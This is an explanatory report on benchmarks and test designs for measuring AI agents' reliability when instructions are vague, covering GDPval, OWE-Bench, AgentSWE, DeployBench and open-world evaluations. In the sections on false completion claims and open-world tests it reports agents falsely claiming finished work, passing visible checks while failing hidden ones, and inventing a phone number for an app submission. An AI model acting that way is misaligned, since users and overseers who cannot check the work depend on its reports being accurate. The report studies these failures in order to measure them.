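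The type of output is a more likely cause. GDPval tasks mostly require research and writing, and typically produce text or office files. RLI requires work that a client looks at or listens to, such as an animation for a set of earbuds or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". Current models are much weaker at this kind of work. The few successes in the original study were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, where models already had the necessary skills.

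Tools contribute to the same problem. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable programs. A freelancer would have used the standard software. GDPval's agents mostly needed web search, a way to run code, and programs for ordinary documents.

GDPval and RLI both compare the AI's work with a professional's, but disagreement among graders affects their scores differently. GDPval's experts agreed in only 71% of comparisons, and random errors push a preference score toward 50%. If graders chose wrongly in 20% of comparisons, a model that deserved to win 4% would win 22%. The effect is probably smaller for terrible work, because an expert would seldom prefer an eight-second video. RLI reduces such errors by using a majority vote of three evaluators.

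No study has changed these conditions one at a time on the same projects, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributes to the gap. The evidence points mainly to output types and tools. GDPval also tested shorter briefs and found that missing context lowers performance further, a loss that neither headline score includes.

### Requirements from companies

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vagueness that GDPval and RLI removed. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Their requests are loosely worded and leave constraints unstated, and the relevant information is often spread over several documents. The researchers worked with the companies to turn each requirement into a task that a computer can grade. Many tasks combine several grading methods, such as a checklist, a comparison with a reference answer and a language model's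 judgment.

Of the 14 combinations of models and harnesses tested, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest, with 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. A company that chose a model by its score in one harness and used it in another could therefore get much worse results than it expected. Scores also varied by type of work, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

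AlphaEval's tasks are closer to ordinary requests than GDPval's, but the benchmark doesn't show how much vagueness lowers the score. Measuring that would require a second version of the tasks with the missing details added, like the paired requests in RealSWE. The score of 64.41 is an average over different grading methods, so it doesn't mean companies would accept 64% of the work.

Companies may not know exactly what they want either. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. A quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their agents, and 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. Asking clarifying questions won't reveal a company's standard if nobody there has decided on one.

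In other office work, the necessary facts exist but are hard to find. APEX-Agents tests this with 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, which sells evaluation data and so benefits from demand for harder tests. The instructions are complete, but the agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham note that Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of work in the three professions.

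### Partial credit for professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields, built with help from over 250 industry experts. The tasks must have verifiable results, so the benchmark is well-specified. In the original study, agents fully passed an average of fewer than 1% of tasks on the hardest tier.

The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports an early leaderboard on which GPT-5.5 in Codex fully passed 24.0% of the tasks but had a mean score of 42.8%, which includes partial credit. Someone who needs a finished job would care mostly about the pass rate, though partial work can still save time if the mistakes are easy to find.

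OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on this benchmark of 59.3% for the new model and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure it used, but it is probably the mean score, because the 48.7% it lists for Claude Fable 5 is closer to that model's mean score on the early leaderboard (40.5%) than to its pass rate (22.0%). If so, GPT-6 Astra fully completes fewer than 59.3% of the tasks, perhaps far fewer.

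OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra handles incomplete instructions better than earlier models, filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI gives examples, but Agents' Last Exam can't confirm the claim because its tasks are meant to have one verifiable result.

### How much work the benchmarks cover

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which compares agent benchmarks with official lists of US occupations and skills. They mapped 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. The mapping shows that benchmark builders concentrate on programming, while most employment and economic value are in other kinds of work.

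GDPval was partly a response to this imbalance, but even its coverage is limited. Its 220 public assignments cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, such as analyzing data, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

Counting occupations or tasks also overstates coverage, because a benchmark may include only the most clearly specified part of a job. Law can count as covered even if no task requires interviewing a client. GDPval leaves out assignments that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication with other people. RLI leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and project management. In much professional work, people find out what the job is through those conversations.

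Brand and Burnham compare a high score on GDPval or RLI to a high score on SWE-bench Verified. High scores on SWE-bench Verified coincided with a large change in how programmers work, but AI didn't replace them. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time producing documents and designs, and more time planning, delegating and checking. If that happens, writing a complete brief will become a larger part of the job, but both benchmarks provide the brief.

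## Tests that would measure reliability under vague instructions

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give agents a complete brief, but people at work rarely give one. A test of reliability under vague instructions has to leave information out of the request and still grade the result fairly. Researchers have tried several designs that partly meet these requirements.

### The same task with full and vague instructions

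RealSWE and the GDPval experiment with shortened briefs compare an agent's scores on full and vague versions of the same tasks. This pairing makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose an agent solves 50% of 400 tasks with full instructions and 44% with vague ones. If the vague instructions were for a different 400 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of that six-point difference would be about 3.5 points, so the difference could be luck. If the tasks are the same, and the agent solves 10% of them only with full instructions and 4% only with vague ones, the standard error is about 1.8 points.

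The vague versions take little work to make once the full tasks exist, because a language model can write them and the grader stays the same. But the grader may require a choice that nobody could infer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) shortened shopping requests such as "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt", and had GPT-4o compare each purchase with the original product. An agent that buys a blue shirt gets a low score even though its purchase fits the request. The comparison is fair only if the agent can ask about the color or infer it, for example from earlier orders.

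Testers should also give the vague version to professionals. If their scores drop as much as the agent's, the result is better evidence of a problem with the request than of a weakness in AI.

### A price for each question

LHAW gave its agents a tool for asking the user questions. If there is no penalty for asking, however, an agent can get the best score by asking about everything. A test can prevent this by penalizing questions and mistakes in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

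Suppose a guess is right 60% of the time, a wrong guess costs 30 minutes and a question costs 5. Guessing loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average. Asking saves those 12 minutes for 5, a net gain of 7. With g for the chance that a guess is right, L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − g) × L > c,

or when g is below 1 − c/L. Here that threshold is 83%.

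| Chance that a guess is right | Average loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask, saving 7 |
| 75% | 7.5 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask, saving 2.5 |
| 83% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | No difference |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Guess, saving 2 |
| 95% | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes | Guess, saving 3.5 |

An agent whose guesses improve from 60% to 90% should therefore stop asking this question, and a test that rewarded every question would penalize it for stopping. But if a wrong guess wastes five hours, even an agent that guesses right 90% of the time loses 30 minutes on average and should ask. Confidence thresholds for factual answers follow the same logic.

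The table assumes that the user always knows the answer. If only a share r of questions get a useful answer, a question saves r(1 − g)L on average. Only about 37% of the questions asked by Clariti, the small model trained to ask about bug reports, had an answer in the full report. At that rate, a question in the table's first row would save 4.4 minutes but take 5, so the agent should guess instead of asking.

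Dong and colleagues built an agent that makes this calculation itself. It estimates how likely each possible meaning of the request is and how well its best action would turn out. It then simulates the possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve the outcome. If no question would help enough to justify asking it, the agent acts. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. The method relies on the model's probability estimates, so an overconfident model would ask too few questions.

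*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. If the user in the example could correct a wrong guess in 10 minutes instead of 30, guessing would lose 4 minutes on average and asking would no longer be worthwhile. The burden of a question also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on people in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came.

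The price also rises when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each could ask, search old records or continue with other parts of its task. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

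pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With both probabilities at 50%, that chance is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third, so searching soon stops being worthwhile. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how the agents delayed one another cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know the probabilities.

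A test with penalties is inexpensive to run if a language model plays the user, but simulated users can be more helpful than real ones. Testers also choose the size of the penalties, and a different choice can change which agent scores highest, so they should report results for several penalty sizes.

### Hidden cases

A request can leave out conditions as well as facts. Someone who asks for a faster database expects correct results even for queries that weren't among the examples. A test can check this by giving the agent some cases to work with and grading the finished product on others. The hidden cases have to follow from the request, or they are as unfair as the SWE-bench tests that required a function name the agent was never given.

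*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) used this test design for 26 engineering tasks. In one, the agent designs an electric aircraft from a brief, a parts catalog and a working first design. The agent can make a few practice flights, but the grader flies the finished aircraft in 34 other conditions with varied wind and missions. A score of 0 means no improvement on the first design, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result.

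The three strongest models scored 64 on the cases they could see and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the average gap was 18 points, or 12 excluding two tasks whose visible cases were deliberately drawn from a different setting. When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their scores, their forecasts implied a gap of only 5.5 points.

Agents estimated their own scores in 89% of runs, but mostly from cases like the ones they already had, so the gap was not simply a failure to check. In one experiment, giving agents an extra hour and telling them to validate every change did not improve their hidden scores. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

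The visible cases were still useful for comparing models because they ranked them almost as the hidden cases did, in line with Hardt's argument about rankings. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the visible ones. In a drawing task, it rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts.

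Running Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench cost $105 per attempt, so eight attempts at each of the 26 tasks cost about $22,000 before hardware. Scores also depend on the setup. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although most of the longer runs finished within four. The builders rejected tasks that leading agents did well on, so the scores don't represent typical engineering work. Hidden cases can test only for requirements that a competent person would infer, so they can't cover a preference that the user never mentioned.

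### False claims that the work is finished

Someone who can't check the work has to rely on the agent's report. A benchmark with hidden cases can measure how often that report is wrong.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build or improve other agents in 25 tasks. When the task is to build an agent from scratch, the builder gets a written requirement and two examples, and six hidden cases test the parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Eleven attempts scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

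The researchers also compared the builders' final reports with their own records. In 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on agents the builders had optimized, the builder reported finishing something that the records contradicted. No report in which a builder acknowledged partial failure contained such a claim. One finished agent reported that its run was complete even though it had left four of its five required output categories empty in every hidden case.

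*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found more false claims of success in simpler work. It gave agents a research paper, its code and an empty computer, and asked them to make the software run. A hidden check then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. The five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it had reported success. Since only 74 of the 255 attempts passed, at most 74 reports of success could have been correct, so at least about 45% were wrong.

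In one failure, the agent tested a toy model and never installed a package that the paper's experiment needed. This followed the wording of the prompt, which asked for "a simple test", but the purpose of the job called for a stronger check. A user with a vague request would depend on the agent to see that. Such evaluations take a lot of work to build, though. For this one, the researchers first had to get each paper's software running themselves.

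### Repeated runs and reworded requests

A single score can't show whether an agent would succeed if it tried again, or if a colleague worded the request differently. *AgentSWE* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 when it built the same tutoring feature three times under the same conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency formula appears earlier, have the broadest set of measures, with twelve grouped under four headings. They applied these to GAIA, a test of general assistants, and to part of τ-bench.

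| Heading | What it covers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost in repeated runs | Low outcome consistency for all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, tool failures or changes in data format, as a share of normal accuracy | Most models coped with failures and format changes; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
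| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violation is | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. The small overall gain in reliability over two years came mostly from τ-bench. On GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended, reliability barely improved.

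Some of these measures need care. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48% after rewording, robustness is 48/60 = 0.8. An agent that solves 10% of tasks either way scores a perfect 1. Five runs are also few. When an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, the average consistency score from K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

With five runs, a task the agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the agent looks more consistent than it is.

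Testers could adapt the method to vague requests by writing several short versions of a request that all leave out the same detail, then running each version several times. Five runs and five rewordings cost about ten times as much as a single run. Testers would still have to read the consistency score alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the required reliability should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable in an automated process.

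### Expert acceptance with a human baseline

When a request allows many good results, experts can judge whether a result is acceptable without requiring one particular answer. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's review by maintainers all use expert judgment in this way. To extend this method to vague requests, testers would give an agent and a professional the same short request, then have other experts review both results without knowing who produced them. Testers could also use the human results to correct for inconsistent reviewers, as METR did.

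Experts are expensive. A GDPval comparison takes more than an hour, so three experts judging each of 220 results would need over 660 hours for one model. They may also disagree, or agree mainly because nearly all the work is bad, as may have happened with the Remote Labor Index. A statistic that corrects for chance helps to tell. Suppose two experts each accept 10% of results and agree 90% of the time. By chance alone they would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance is

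(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

on a scale where 1 is perfect. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 on a closely related scale for exploratory tests and 0.80 for decisions about whether to deploy a system.

Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the share across the field may differ. Caban also argues that errors compound. If a test loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulated user and 25% in the grading, it retains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. This is a rough model with invented losses, but it is a good reason to check every stage.

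Experts may agree about what a client wanted and still be wrong. A test of vague requests should therefore include the client's verdict where possible, as well as an expert's opinion of the work's quality.

### Measuring real use

The most direct test is to measure how the system performs with real users. A company could randomly assign real requests to an agent that asks questions or to one that doesn't, then compare the total time until the user has an acceptable result. Usage logs are easier to collect and could also supply realistic values for the calculation above, such as how long people take to answer a question and how much work a wrong guess creates.

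In Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, the case for such tests rests on a review of 28 deployments (25 by another count in the same paper) in education, healthcare, software and law. Mondal and Bhardwaj identify three recurring causes of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness:

- The test measures an easy substitute. Code can pass its tests and still be insecure, as nearly 40% of AI-generated solutions were in one study.
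- The test ends too early. Students may finish an exercise with a chatbot and be unable to do a similar one alone later.
- The average hides who loses out. A system can work well overall and fail in a particular hospital or for a particular group of patients.

One definition of a system's usefulness is the change in what a person can do, measured against the same person either before using the system or working without it. The choice of baseline matters because someone may work faster with an assistant while becoming worse at the job without it.

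The review shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Its cases aren't a random sample of deployments, and some of the systems, such as Epic's sepsis warning, are not generative AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose long-term measurement but did not run a trial.

METR's trials of coding tools showed two problems with field tests. The first trial gave only a rough estimate, and halving its confidence interval would take about four times as many tasks. In the second, developers withheld tasks. Usage logs don't depend on developers submitting tasks to a trial, but, like OpenAI's, they cover only what users choose to delegate.

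### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying a few long tasks in real settings. Experimenters help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, then read its logs closely instead of reducing the run to a score. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability but also understate it, for example when a login check stops an otherwise capable agent.

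In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

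Apple's form required a phone number, which nobody had given the agent, so it made one up. This was visible in the logs but not in the outcome. In the same run, the agent had asked for help with the login details. The researchers suggest that their own instructions may have encouraged the invention, because they had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. A test that sets too large a penalty for asking questions could also encourage agents to make up information.

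One success says little about reliability. An agent that succeeds only one time in twenty will still produce a successful first run 5% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't cleanly rank models and are hard to repeat exactly. They recommend that experimenters:

- state what ability they are measuring
- record every human intervention
- analyze the logs and publish them
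- monitor the agent during the run
- do a practice run first
- report the cost.

### Choosing between the designs

More realistic tests are usually harder to repeat. Another team can rerun a paired test next year with the same files and grader, but nobody can recreate the same customers, colleagues and deadlines. Even controlled tests can give unstable results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents' rankings can change with the choice of tasks, judge and hidden cases.

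How to grade a vague task fairly depends on where the missing information is. If the user has it, the agent needs a way to ask. If a competent person could infer it, hidden test cases can check whether the agent did. If several results would be acceptable, an expert or the client has to judge. When a test mixes these situations without labeling them, its results can't show whether an agent failed because it guessed badly or because the grader was unreasonable.

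Cost also limits what testers can do. Testing 100 tasks with full and vague instructions, with and without a tool for asking questions, and running each combination five times takes 2,000 attempts. At $2 per attempt, that costs $4,000 per model, but at the OWE-Bench cost for Claude Fable 5.2, it costs about $210,000. *AI Agents That Matter* argued in 2024 for reporting dollar costs next to accuracy, after simple repeated calls to a model had beaten more complex agents for less money. It also found that most agent benchmarks lacked a suitable set of hidden tasks, which makes it easy for developers to tune their agents to the test.

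Testing can sensibly begin with paired tasks, priced questions and repeated runs, which are cheap enough to use on many models. Experts can then review a sample of the best agents' results, and a field trial can test the one or two agents that a company might use. If the field results differ from the earlier ones, the company should base its own decision on the field results and use the logs to improve the cheaper tests.

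| Design | What it measures | Realism | Repeatability | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and vague versions of a task | Loss from a missing detail | Medium | High | Twice as many runs | The grader may demand a detail that nobody could infer |
| Priced questions to the user | Whether the agent asks when it is worthwhile | Medium | High with a simulated user | Building the user and setting prices | The simulated user may be too helpful, or the prices wrong |
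| Hidden cases | Whether work holds up beyond the examples, and whether "finished" is true | Medium to high | High while the cases stay secret | Expert-built tasks and long runs | Unfair cases, or tasks chosen for difficulty |
| Repeated runs and rewordings | Consistency and sensitivity to wording | Depends on the tasks | High | About ten times a single run | Consistent failure can look reliable |
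| Expert acceptance with a human baseline | Whether the result meets professional standards | High | Medium | Hours of expert time | Experts may disagree, or not know what the client wanted |
| Randomized or logged use | Effect on real users and their work | Highest | Low | Many participants, or access to private logs | Users choose the tasks, and success may be unclear |
| Open-world evaluation | What an agent can do in a real setting, and how it behaves | High | Low | Close supervision and log analysis | One success may be luck |
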